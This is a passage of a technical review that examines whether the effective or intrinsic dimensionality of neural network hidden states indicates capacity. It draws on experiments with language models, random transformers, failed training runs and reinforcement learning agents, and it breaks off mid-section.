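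People show a similar split between useful and total dimensionality. Tang, Mattar and colleagues (2018), in *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity*, scanned 20 people over four days as they learned the monetary values of twelve abstract shapes. The researchers measured how easily a linear readout could separate the brain responses to different shapes. Quick learners scored higher, with a correlation of 0.56 across the 19 people they could analyse. When the researchers shuffled the shape labels, so that the measure reflected the spread of the responses regardless of shape, quick learners scored lower. A PR, which ignores labels, is closer to the shuffled measure.

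### What the extra labellings cost

Cover's recurrence also shows how more dimensions make learning harder. The labellings that split in two when a new point arrives are exactly those that leave its label undetermined. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the probability of this is $C(p,N-1)/C(p,N)$. For 20 labelled points and a 21st without a label, the formulas give:

| Dimensions | Labellings of 20 points a readout can produce | Share of all 1,048,576 | Share of these that leave the 21st label open |
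|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% | 65% |
| 15 | 1,038,504 | 99% | 98% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% | nearly 100% |

In 20 dimensions, a readout's perfect fit to 20 examples gives no information by itself about the next one. In practice, learning procedures are biased toward certain boundaries, such as those with the widest gap between the groups. Whether that bias leads to a good guess depends on how the points are arranged.

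Random noise is the extreme case. Suppose we replace each text's hidden state with a vector of 4,096 independent random numbers. Given enough samples, the PR of these vectors approaches 4,096, the highest value that the width allows. A readout could fit any labelling of 4,096 of them, but it would do no better than chance on fresh noise drawn for the same texts. Fusi and colleagues point out that in the brain, too, a separation that depends on noise fails on the next trial, so the monkey experiment tested every split on trials that the readout had not seen.

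A language model run twice on the same text gives nearly the same hidden states, so repeating trials would not expose the problem. A table that assigned every text its own random but fixed vector would be perfectly repeatable and have the maximum PR. But a readout trained on those vectors would be useless on new text, because even a paraphrase of a training example would get an unrelated vector. To generalise, a model has to give similar inputs similar states.

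This requirement limits how evenly the variance can spread. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the variance of the *n*-th principal component fell roughly as 1/*n*. They also proved that a smooth code for stimuli that vary in *D* dimensions needs a spectrum that falls faster than $n^{-(1+2/D)}$. If it falls more slowly, tiny changes in the stimulus can cause large changes in the response. A 1/*n* spectrum over 4,096 components has a PR of only about 48. For two-dimensional stimuli, the limiting exponent is 2, and a spectrum with that exponent has a PR of about 2.5.

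The theorem concerns the tail of an infinite spectrum, so a finite number of components can escape it, but nearby inputs then have less similar states. On the winding curve, which has a PR of 100, moving 1% of the way around turns the state through about a right angle. A readout trained at one point would generalize almost not at all to a point 1% further on, and it would need examples from about a hundred places to learn an arbitrary pattern along the curve. Text has no exact equivalent of a small change, though a paraphrase comes close.

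People sometimes sum up these costs by saying that high-dimensional codes generalise badly from few examples, but the truth is less simple. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, calculated the error of a simple readout that places its boundary using the difference between the average positive and average negative example. Its tasks all depend on the same few underlying variables. Under certain conditions, the error falls as any one of four quantities rises:

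- how strongly the activity varies with the underlying variables;
- how well separate variables keep to separate directions, with equal variance;
- how well noise stays out of those directions;
- the PR.

With the other three fixed, a higher PR therefore lowers the error, because noise from different trials overlaps less. The effect is largest when examples are few. But real codes rarely change in one respect at a time. In the same theory, the best possible code for a small training set has a low PR, since it shrinks the variables that are least informative about the labels. As the number of examples grows, the best code expands those variables and its PR rises, so the same PR can be too high for a small training set and too low for a large one. The formula also predicted the error of readouts trained on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

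### Classes as objects

Most useful distinctions apply to whole categories rather than single points. A readout for "this text is a complaint" has to put every complaint on the same side of the boundary. In 2018, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky calculated how many such categories a linear readout can handle, treating each category as a single object, or manifold. Capacity here is the largest ratio of objects to dimensions, *P*/*N*, at which a readout can separate nearly every random labelling of the objects.

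A simple case shows why the dimension of each object matters. Suppose each object extends without limit in *D* directions. The boundary must then run parallel to all of them, or it would cut through the object. With *P* objects this uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions, and leaves *P* single points to separate in the remaining *N* − *PD*. Cover's rule of two points per dimension gives $P = 2(N-PD)$, so

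$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{1}{D+\tfrac12},$$

which is the value that Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, state for this case. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a readout could handle about 51 objects of dimension 80, or about 200 objects of dimension 20. Real categories have a limited extent, which makes them easier to separate. The theory therefore also includes a radius for each object, and it defines the object's dimension from the points that hold the separating boundary in place.

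Cohen and colleagues applied this to AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The dimension of each class, such as "giant panda", fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, while the capacity rose. In an untrained copy of the network, the dimension and radius hardly changed. The researchers then calculated the capacity of balls that had the measured dimensions but kept the radius from the input layer. These had 90% of the true capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When the balls instead had the measured radii and kept the dimensions from the input layer, capacity rose only slightly. The fall in dimension within each class was therefore the main cause of the rise in capacity. Both the class dimension and the PR rose in some intermediate layers before they fell.

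States can have lower dimension within classes and higher dimension between them at the same time, and a PR computed on all the states together mixes the two. Suppose 100 classes each shrink to a single point, and the 100 points are equally far from each other. The points span 99 directions, their PR is 99, and a readout can group the classes in any way. If 10,000 points are instead scattered evenly over the same 99 directions and assigned at random to 100 classes of 100 points, the PR is again close to 99, but the readout can reliably separate only about two classes.

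### More features than directions

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents along some direction, such as the text being in French. If all these directions had to be at right angles to each other, the network's width would cap the number of features. But Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022, using tiny networks, that a network can store more features than it has coordinates when each feature is rarely active, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. They call this superposition. Because of it, a PR of 400 does not necessarily mean about 400 features.

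High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even among a million random directions, the most similar pair has a cosine of only about 0.11. A readout for one feature picks up slight interference from every other active feature. If 20 others are active at equal strength, the interference is typically about 7% of the feature's signal, which a threshold easily excludes. If 1,000 are active, it rises to about 50%, and the readout becomes unreliable.

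The PR cannot keep up with the number of features. If *m* independent features have equal variance and random directions in a space of *d* dimensions, the trace formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{d} ,$$

which has the same form as the law for small samples. With a width of 4,096, a thousand features give a PR of about 800, ten thousand give 2,900 and a million give 4,080. Beyond ten thousand features, multiplying their number by a hundred raises the PR by only 40%. Unequal features weaken the link further. A feature that appears once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the variance, and therefore to the PR, however important it is when it does appear.

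### A property of the design

Trajectory length, a measure once used to study the expressivity of architectures, sounds much like the dimensionality of a trajectory. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues passed a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, through networks with random weights and measured the curve's length after each layer. The trajectory here runs across inputs, not across the tokens of a text. If the weights are large enough, the expected length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Raghu and colleagues took this as a sign that deeper architectures can compute more complicated functions. Since the growth appears even in untrained networks, it is useful for studying depth as a design choice but doesn't show what any one network can do.

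The participation ratio (PR) is measured for one set of weights and one set of inputs, and it can be low even when the computation is hard. Consider a network that decides whether a long number is prime and whose last layer has one state for "yes" and another for "no". The two states lie on a line, so the last layer's PR is 1, even though an architecture needs considerable expressivity to compute the answer.

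### A ceiling that is rarely reached

The PR bounds Cover's ceiling only from below, because it is a lower bound on the rank. If a cloud of hidden states has a PR of 400, at least 400 of the states are linearly independent, and a linear readout could give those 400 any labels. A low PR does not set an upper limit on the rank, since the states may also span thousands of low-variance directions.

The ceiling is also extremely high. For 10,000 texts, states that span 50 directions in general position allow about 10¹³³ different labellings, and states that span 4,096 directions allow more than 10²⁹⁰⁰. Most of these labellings are of no use to anyone. A task needs only a few particular ones, such as which texts are in French, and the count doesn't show whether those are possible.

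A model also need not use every direction in which its activations vary. If the output matrix gives zero weight to some direction of the vector it multiplies, variation along that direction can raise the PR without changing any next-token probability.

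## Experiments that change the text

A model's width and weights are the same for every text it processes. If effective dimensionality measured the model's capacity, it should therefore stay about the same across texts. Researchers can test this by running the same model on different texts.

### A grammar with adjustable freedom

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* introduces an artificial grammar that produces 17-word English sentences whose word classes always appear in the same order. The paper counts 12 categories, such as nationalities, jobs and colours, with 50 words in each. If the choices are all independent, the grammar can produce 50¹², or about 2 × 10²⁰, sentences.

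The researchers then reduced the number of free choices by coupling neighbouring words. For example, coupling in threes allows "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" but not "strong French doctor". Coupling in twos leaves six free choices, in threes four, and in fours three, which allows only 125,000 sentences. Coupling doesn't change how often each word appears. They also made a shuffled copy of each version, with the words of every sentence in random order, which destroys the meaning.

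Researchers ran samples of 10,000 sentences through seven Pythia models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each layer's set of hidden states, they estimated the intrinsic dimension (ID) with TwoNN and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

The intrinsic dimension (ID) and the number of components both fell as coupling tightened. In Pythia models of different sizes, the ID was about 25 higher for freely chosen words than for words coupled in fours. Shuffling reduced the ID to a narrow, low range but increased the number of components.

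The researchers explain the split by comparing each measure with the size of the text after compression by gzip, which shortens files by exploiting repeated strings. In seven of the nine models, the component count put the eight versions of the text in almost the same order as gzip did, with rank correlations of 0.86 or more. ID did not correlate significantly with compressed size in any model. They conclude that linear dimensionality follows the surface variety of the text, while ID follows the meaningful ways its words combine.

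There is good evidence against treating high linear dimensionality as a sign of expressive capacity, because the same model had higher dimensionality on word salad than on sentences. The clearest exception was Pythia-160M, where the correlation was −0.5. Outlier coordinates held so much of the variance that fewer than 50 components covered 99% of it for shuffled text in the middle layers.

Shuffling tokens raises the intrinsic dimension (ID) within a single text, although it lowers the ID of a prompt cloud. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the ID of the token trajectory for each of 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens. The ID peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher when they shuffled the tokens. They attribute the lower ID of intact text to the tokens of a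 coherent passage concerning the same subject, so that their states differ in fewer ways. The two results are compatible because the ID of a prompt cloud reflects differences between sentences, while the ID of a token trajectory reflects differences between tokens in one passage.

### Width and the participation ratio

The seven Pythia models differ in width, so the researchers could also hold the text fixed and see how each measure grows with width. They averaged each measure over layers and fitted a straight line to it against width. The slopes below give the increase for each extra coordinate. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

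| Text | Components for 99% of variance, per extra coordinate | TwoNN estimate, per extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, all choices free | 0.46 | 0.0023 |
| Grammar, words coupled in fours | 0.36 | −0.0003 |
| Grammar, all choices free, shuffled | 0.62 | 0.0011 |
| Natural text from the Pile | 0.81 | 0.0017 |

The component count grows in proportion to the width, with correlations above 0.99. The researchers describe the ID as of order ten, which here means tens, since coupling alone can change it by 25. They also call it stable, which is fair relative to the component count, though the ID is not quite constant. From Pythia-160M (768 coordinates wide) to Pythia-12B (5,120 wide), the slopes for the Pile imply about 3,500 more components and an ID about 7.5 higher.

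The researchers also computed the participation ratio (PR) but declined to interpret it because they considered the values "nonsensical". They describe the PR as lower than the ID in the text but higher in two figure captions. The text must be right, because they object that the PR broke the rule that ID cannot exceed linear dimensionality, and only a PR below the ID would break it.

But that rule applies to the rank, the number of directions that a cloud spans, and the PR can be far smaller. The earlier worked spectrum, with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of 1, has a PR of about 4, but normally distributed points with that spectrum have a true ID of 101. In the grammar experiment, the leading components, up to the number given by the PR, covered only 60–80% of the variance. A PR below the ID is therefore not a sign of a mistake, because it can occur whenever a few directions hold most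 of the variance and many weaker ones determine which points are near neighbours.

### The last word of the prompt

Prompt clouds usually hold only last-token states, so the choice of last word can strongly affect the measured intrinsic dimension (ID). Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages per class, each cut off at the noun or preposition. Nouns had a much higher ID at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 different words per class and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher ID.

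The reversal follows from counting neighbours. Suppose *N* passages end in *n* different words, so that each word has $m = N/n$ passages, and suppose that states for the same word lie closer together than states for different words. A given state then has $m-1$ companions that share its word. The GRIDE estimator compares the distances to the neighbours ranked $k/2$ and $k$, which leaves three cases:

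- if $k < m$, both neighbours can share the word, and the estimate describes how one word's state varies with its context;
- if $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour can share the word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes two kinds of distance;
- if $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

The switch therefore starts when the neighbourhood scale equals the number of samples per word, $k = m$, or

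$$n = \frac{N}{k},$$

and it ends at twice that number of words. For 10,000 samples:

| Neighbourhood scale *k* | Switch starts at | Switch ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 different words | 1,250 |
| 32 | about 313 | 625 |
| 128 | about 78 | about 156 |
| 512 | about 20 | about 39 |

The first comparison of nouns and prepositions used *k* = 128 nearest neighbours. The 43 prepositions had about 230 passages each on average, so most neighbourhoods could stay within one word. The 2,600 nouns had fewer than four each, so nearly all the neighbours belonged to other nouns. It therefore compared the variation of single prepositions across contexts with the spread of the whole noun vocabulary. In the matched comparison, most neighbourhoods could stay within one word for both classes.

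Osman and colleagues tested the rule with eleven sets of 10,000 passages. The number of different nouns ending the passages in a set ranged from one to 10,000. At six scales from 16 to 512, the estimates followed nearly the same curve when plotted against $k/m$, and all rose where the rule predicted. The switch also appeared at the predicted point in seven other models and with the maximum-likelihood estimator. The assumption about neighbours holds best in early and middle layers, where nearly all of the nearest $m-1$ neighbours share the word. In the final layers, this fraction falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets. Sets near the switch also show a second, late peak in ID, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the switch.

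Below the switch, a greater variety of words leaves fewer samples of each, and the ID falls. Above it, greater variety raises the ID until the estimate levels off.

This complicates the shuffling result. Every intact sentence in the artificial grammar ends in one of 50 job names, which gives each last word about 200 sentences. After shuffling, about a quarter of the sentences end in "the" or "then", and the rest end in some 600 other words, with roughly a dozen sentences each. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, so both versions probably fall below the switch, where fewer samples per word lower the estimate. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of last word rather than the loss of meaning. The change of last word can't explain the whole drop, because Cheng and colleagues found the same drop for ordinary text, where the last word varies widely with or without shuffling.

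### Sentence structure

Matched pairs of sentences avoid most of this problem. Baroni and colleagues found that their six models gave higher intrinsic dimension for sentence structures that linguists class as more complex. In one set of pairs, the two sentences differ only in a conjunction. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" joins two clauses, while replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. Both versions end in the same verb, so the last word cannot account for the difference in intrinsic dimension.

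The gap between the two versions grew with the depth of nesting. It was large in all six models for sentences of four clauses, smaller for three, and absent or very small for two. It usually appeared around the layers where the ID for ordinary text peaks, and it lasted into the later layers.

The second contrast gave a different result. It compared sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", with sentences that people find easier to process, such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences had the higher ID only up to about the peak. After that, the two curves merged or, in four of the six models, the easier sentences had the higher ID. Baroni and colleagues point out that the easier sentences end inside their nested clause, so their last token may still reflect the nesting. In the third contrast,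 ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones, with no clear link to the peak.

In the experiment, changing the grammar changed the estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) even when the words hardly changed. However, the harder sentences also had higher surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token) in every model. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the ID of a token trajectory also correlates strongly with average surprisal, so the pairs cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of unpredictability. Absolute ID values also depended on length, with the highest in 100-word passages and the lowest in sentences of 8 to 13 words.

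Baroni and colleagues tested whether the differences matter for behaviour by removing one layer at a time and counting how often the model's predicted next token stayed the same. Removing a layer generally changed the prediction more often for nested clauses than for joined ones. In four of the six models, accuracy dipped clearly when they removed layers around the ID peak. The other two contrasts showed no such difference.

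### Prompts about time

Changing a short phrase can slightly change the estimated dimension. *Time in the Residual Stream* tested seven models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings", followed by a phrase such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". The TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were mostly between 10 and 16. In every model, the estimate was 0.3 to 1.4 higher for sentences with a long-term phrase than for sentences with a short-term one. Among the four Qwen3 models, this gap grew with model size. The paper also reports that adding a time phrase slightly lowered the estimate compared with the sentence alone.

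For these prompts, the researchers also report that local dimensionality, measured by the TwoNN estimate, fell with depth in five of the seven models while global effective rank rose. The local decline was uneven. For the short-term prompts, the rank correlation between the TwoNN estimate and depth was between −0.83 and −0.35 in four of the five models, but −0.05 in the fifth, which is no trend. In the other two models it was slightly positive.

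The two trends are compatible because near neighbours can line up along fewer directions while the cloud as a whole spreads over more. In most of the models, the PR differed from both, starting high, falling close to 1 in the middle layers and rising slightly at the end. The effective rank here uses unsquared singular values, as RankMe does, so it gives the dominant direction much less weight than the PR does. The formulas don't subtract the mean, so the dominant direction may be an offset that all the states share.

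The largest effect in the study probably comes from repeated prompts. In a second data set, the model had to infer the time scale from an activity, as in "The household is covering seasonal utility costs". The versions without a time scale contained only the opening words, such as "The household is". In the Qwen3 models, these openings had an ID of about 2 at every depth, and adding the activity raised it to 12–14. The researchers conclude that such a prompt gains its dimensionality only once it has a time scale.

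But the data set contains 7,064 openings and only 711 different ones. "The individual is" occurs 584 times and "The patient is" 511 times. Identical prompts produce identical hidden states, apart from rounding errors, so most of the points in this cloud are copies, and an estimator based on nearest-neighbour distances can't give a meaningful dimension for it. Repetition probably also explains why the type of prompt accounted for about four-fifths of the variance in the PR in this data set, but 2% to 45% when the prompts named the time scale outright.

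### Separating the text from the model

Running the same text through a model at successive stages of its training shows what the weights contribute. Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved during training, and the artificial-grammar experiments used them for three sizes, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In all three, the ID of intact sentences fell sharply shortly before training step 1,000 and then spread out across the layers. Scores on tests of science questions, physical common sense and reading comprehension began to rise at about the same step.

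The ID fell just as the models began to gain ability, which suggests a link between the two. However, the change is not specific to language that makes sense. The same turn appeared for shuffled sentences, for natural text and for the component count, so it seems to mark a general reorganisation of the hidden states. A fall in ID as ability grows also fits poorly with the claim about expressive capacity.

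The effect of coupling is more informative. Before training, text with more free choices already had a higher ID, whether intact or shuffled, so an untrained network passes on some of the variety in its input. Around step 1,000, the difference between free and coupled text shrank for shuffled sentences but settled at about 25 for intact ones. Training thus determines how much of the text's variety the last hidden state keeps.

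The component count depends mostly on the model's width. On intact sentences with free choices, the fitted slope implies about 2,000 more components in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-160M, and coupling the words in fours reduces that growth by less than a quarter. The ID depends more on the number of free choices. Removing nine of the 12 lowers the ID by about 25, whereas the same increase in width adds about 10 to the fitted estimate, on a slope that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

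Researchers can't adjust the number of free choices in natural text, but they can measure how well a text's properties predict its ID. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated an ID for each excerpt of up to 100 tokens from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in a fixed set of 15,000 others. They predicted this ID from 46 features, including sentence length, the proportions of nouns and pronouns, the depth of the grammatical structure and word frequency. The features explained 51% of the variation between excerpts in the middle layers of Pythia, 55% in Qwen2.5 and 44% in Apertus, and about a quarter in the early layers. Every excerpt ends at a full stop, so differences in the final token can't explain these results.

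At least about half of this variation comes from the text. The model is the same for every excerpt, so it can't account for the unexplained half, which consists of estimation error and whatever the 46 features miss, such as subject matter. Surprisal alone, used in the same kind of prediction, explained almost none of the variation, so predictability is only a small part of the explanation.

Genre makes a similar difference. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found an ID of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for fiction and opinion in all the models they tested. A model's capacity does not change with the genre of its input, so a difference of this size between two models means little unless both were measured on the same texts.

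## Experiments that change the model

The opposite experiment keeps the texts the same and changes the model. Researchers can train only some of its layers, vary how they train it, or alter its activations while it runs. Any difference in dimensionality then comes from the model. It is harder to tell whether the dimensionality also causes a difference in ability.

### Random middle layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output matrix. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these models solved four tasks perfectly: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, looking up an item in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance. A fifth task required memorisation. Given two integers from 1 to 512,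 the model had to output a third that the researchers had picked at random.

Zhong and Andreas then measured the share of hidden-state variance in the ten largest principal components. A larger share means fewer effective dimensions. The table gives this share after the last layer.

| Task | Top-ten share, fully trained | Top-ten share, random | Accuracy, fully trained | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
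| Modular addition | 13.8% | 44.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 87.3% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| List lookup | 47.7% | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 98.2% | 80.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Memorisation (width 128) | 23.4% | 24.7% | 80.5% | 4.5% |

On the first four tasks, the top ten directions held far more of the variance in both kinds of model than the roughly 1% they would hold if it were spread evenly over 1,024 directions. But the size of that share was a poor guide to accuracy. The random model used fewer dimensions for modular addition and more for the other three tasks, yet accuracy was nearly the same throughout.

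Zhong and Andreas describe the random models as much more concentrated than the trained ones on memorisation, but in their data the gap is large only in the embeddings (27.5% for the random models, 15.0% for the trained ones) and shrinks to one or two percentage points in the layers above. A gap that small can't explain why the random models reached 4.5% accuracy and the trained ones 80.5%. The number of trainable weights can't fully explain the difference in accuracy either, because the random model stored only 0.41 bits per trainable weight, while the full model stored 2.88.

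The difference in dimensionality is clearer for language. In four-layer models 512 wide that learned from simple children's stories, the ten largest components after the last layer held 31.7% of the variance in the random model and 17.6% in the fully trained one. If ten components hold a share *s* of the variance, the PR cannot exceed $10/s^2$, so it is at most about 100 in the random model and 320 in the trained one. The random model also predicted text much worse, doing about as well as a fully trained model 32 wide.

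Zhong and Andreas also controlled how many dimensions a task could need. They built small random transformers as targets and trained other models to reproduce the targets' output probabilities. Models with frozen random layers copied very narrow targets well, but their error rose sharply as the targets widened from 12 coordinates to 16 and then 32, and they fell well behind fully trained models. Frozen layers therefore seem to perform useful computations only in small subspaces. This doesn't show that low dimensionality limits these models' performance, because freezing the layers also restricts which functions they can compute.

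A later study, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), concludes that the low dimensionality of random transformers is a form of collapse that grows with depth. The researchers trained random transformers of several depths on Wikipedia text and found that the final states of different tokens became more alike as the models got deeper. They also tested MixiT, a design that controls the shape of the attention matrices. Its token states stayed distinct, and it gained more from extra layers on an addition task. Zhong and Andreas's earlier results fit this explanation, since their two-layer random models predicted stories better than their four-layer ones.

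### Dimensionality rises in some training runs and falls in others

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is less informative because training doesn't always change dimensionality in the same way. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked the effective rank of a 28-layer model as it learned to predict time series (sequences of measurements). A copy with random starting weights began with its variance spread almost evenly across directions, then lost most of its effective rank in nearly every layer. A copy already trained on language started with a low effective rank, which fell only moderately as it learned time series.

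The researchers also ran ordinary text through the second copy. Its effective rank dropped from about 165 to about 25, and its perplexity rose, meaning it got worse at predicting text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The effective rank had also fallen on time series, but there the model had gained an ability.

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) reports the reverse trend in a small transformer that processes images, where effective rank rose in nearly every layer over 100 passes through the training data. The disagreement may come from different starting points. A network that begins with nearly even variance can only lose effective rank, while one that begins with most of its variance in a few directions has room to gain.

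### Training runs that fail

It is fairer to compare models that share a training recipe but turn out differently. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin trained eight copies of a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Five converged to similar quality. Oskin excluded the other three for poor quality before measuring how interpretable the models were.

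| | Five converged runs | Three excluded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6, 24.4, 39.5 |
| Accuracy at guessing a passage's last word | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.15 |
| PR of the early layers | 98 to 107 | 46, 41, 30 |
| Legibility score | 34 to 38 | 49, 41, 49 |

These runs are the strongest evidence in this section for the claim about expressive capacity. Every converged run had at least twice the PR of every excluded one, and among the excluded runs the PR fell as perplexity rose. But the PR doesn't rank the converged runs by perplexity. The run with the lowest perplexity had a PR of 103, and the run with the highest PR, 107, had the third-lowest perplexity. Oskin regards quality differences within the converged group as noise.

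The design rules out differences in architecture, data and training recipe as explanations, but whatever went wrong in three runs, early or late, could have reduced both the PR and the quality of prediction. Measurements at the end of training can't show which fell first.

The legibility score measures how well the weights of a unit in a feed-forward layer identify the inputs that activate it. All three excluded runs scored above the converged ones. A researcher who selected the most interpretable models could therefore end up with broken ones, so Oskin always reports the score with the PR.

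*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports on 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, trained with different amounts of data, learning rates and other settings. The effective rank of the output matrix helped to predict performance on tasks but did not determine it. This rank describes weights rather than hidden states, so the result bears only indirectly on the participation ratio of activations.

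Game-playing agents that fail can have a higher PR than those that succeed. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari games by trial and error and measured the PR of a 64-unit layer near the output. Scores in the game Pong run from −21 to +21. Of nine agents with all layers trained, the four experts scored at least 18 and had a PR between about 11 and 12.6, while the five that got stuck scored 15 or less and had a PR between 17.7 and about 31. Norton calls the pattern suggestive, since a single agent in the gap between the two groups would break it.

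Norton also trained three Pong agents whose image-processing layers stayed frozen at random weights. Among these, agents with higher PRs scored higher, the reverse of the earlier result. Their scores were 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, and their PRs were 9.6, 11.7 and 13.7. Norton suggests that the frozen layers happen to expose only some of the directions the game requires, so an agent that finds more of them plays better. Pong has only about five underlying variables, the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. An agent that trains its own image layers can learn features for these variables, so a high PR probably reflects activity that doesn't help it play.

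The PR of these agents also depends on the conditions of play. With the same weights, one network trained to play Breakout had a PR of 8.9 when the game executed every command and 3.6 when the game sometimes repeated the previous command instead.

### Local dimension as a signal during training

In *Less Is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in geometry that could warn a developer about problems in a single training run without labelled test data. In most of their experiments, they drew 60,000 token states from a model's last layer, applied the TwoNN estimator to the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and averaged the results.

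One experiment concerned grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only much later. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums as training data. Every version soon got nearly all its training examples right, so training accuracy could not be used to tell which would generalise. The average local dimension on the training data rose at first in every version. It then dropped in those that went on to generalise and stayed roughly flat in those trained on 10% or 15% of the sums, which did not. The drop began at about the same time as accuracy on new sums began to rise, so it is a good indicator of generalisation that requires only training data, but it gives little advance warning.

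The same measure tracked overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples better while getting worse on new ones. In a model that classified emotions in dialogue, the local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then climbed back to about 8 while the error on held-out data also rose. The match with overfitting was imperfect, because accuracy on the rarer emotions kept improving for about two more passes. The final dimension was also still well below the starting one, so a developer has to track it throughout training to see the rise.

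In a third task, tracking what a user wants over the course of a conversation, the local dimension was a better guide to when to stop training than the held-out error. The error reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally suggest stopping, but the local dimension kept falling and accuracy kept improving until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

When Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on dialogues, its local dimension fell mainly on similar text. It dropped by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same collection, but by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit. The researchers warn that the values depend on the sampling choices and cannot be compared between architectures.

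In these experiments, a lower dimension accompanied better generalisation, contrary to the simple claim that a higher dimension indicates greater capacity. Similarly, the intrinsic dimension of the Pythia models fell shortly before their test scores began to rise. Only the grokking experiment systematically varied a factor, the amount of training data. More data caused both the generalisation and the drop in dimension, so the drop need not have caused the generalisation.

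### How far ahead a network predicts

A researcher who changes the training task knows what caused the differences that follow. Ratzon and Barak trained small networks on a line of *S* positions. The network receives a position and a move of up to *A* steps in either direction, where *A* is called the prediction horizon, and has to output the new position. The inputs label positions arbitrarily, so they don't show that position 5 is next to position 6.

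Many different sets of weights solve this task perfectly. When the horizon was short, the trained networks' hidden states had a high participation ratio (PR) and no visible order. When it was long enough, the states collapsed onto a curve that ran through the positions in sequence, and the PR dropped. The horizon needed for this collapse grew in proportion to *S*.

Ratzon and Barak worked out part of the reason for a ring of positions, where stepping past the last one leads back to the first. They calculated the weights that the best-fitting linear predictor applies to the current position, and a PR for this matrix:

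$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{S^3}{(2A+1)\,(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)} .$$

For a ring of 100 positions, this gives an effective dimensionality of about 32 when moves are at most one step, 4 when they are at most ten and 2 when they are at most twenty. With a long horizon, the matrix sends each position to a broad band of nearby ones, which a few slow waves around the ring describe well. Deep networks tend towards solutions of low rank, so they settle on these few directions. Memorising every combination of position and move becomes more complicated as the horizon grows, while the rule "add the move to the position" stays equally simple.

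To see whether this improves generalisation, they trained an image generator to take a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and draw the sum. Some combinations never appeared in training. Generators with a longer horizon had a lower PR in the part of the network that reads the input, and they drew the correct digit more often for the unseen combinations, although results varied widely between runs. But in another type of network, dimensionality rose again once the horizon passed about half the number of positions.

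Because Ratzon and Barak set the horizon, it must be the cause of both the lower participation ratio (PR) and the better generalisation. They did not change the PR separately, so the lower PR could be a by-product of learning the rule. Their networks were also much smaller than language models and learned from tasks with one underlying variable, for which a compact representation is ideal, whereas text has many underlying variables.

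### Training for spread

Researchers can also change the geometry itself during training. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Yanhong Li and colleagues measure how widely hidden states point in different directions. They take the final-layer state $h_i$ of the last token for each of *N* texts and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

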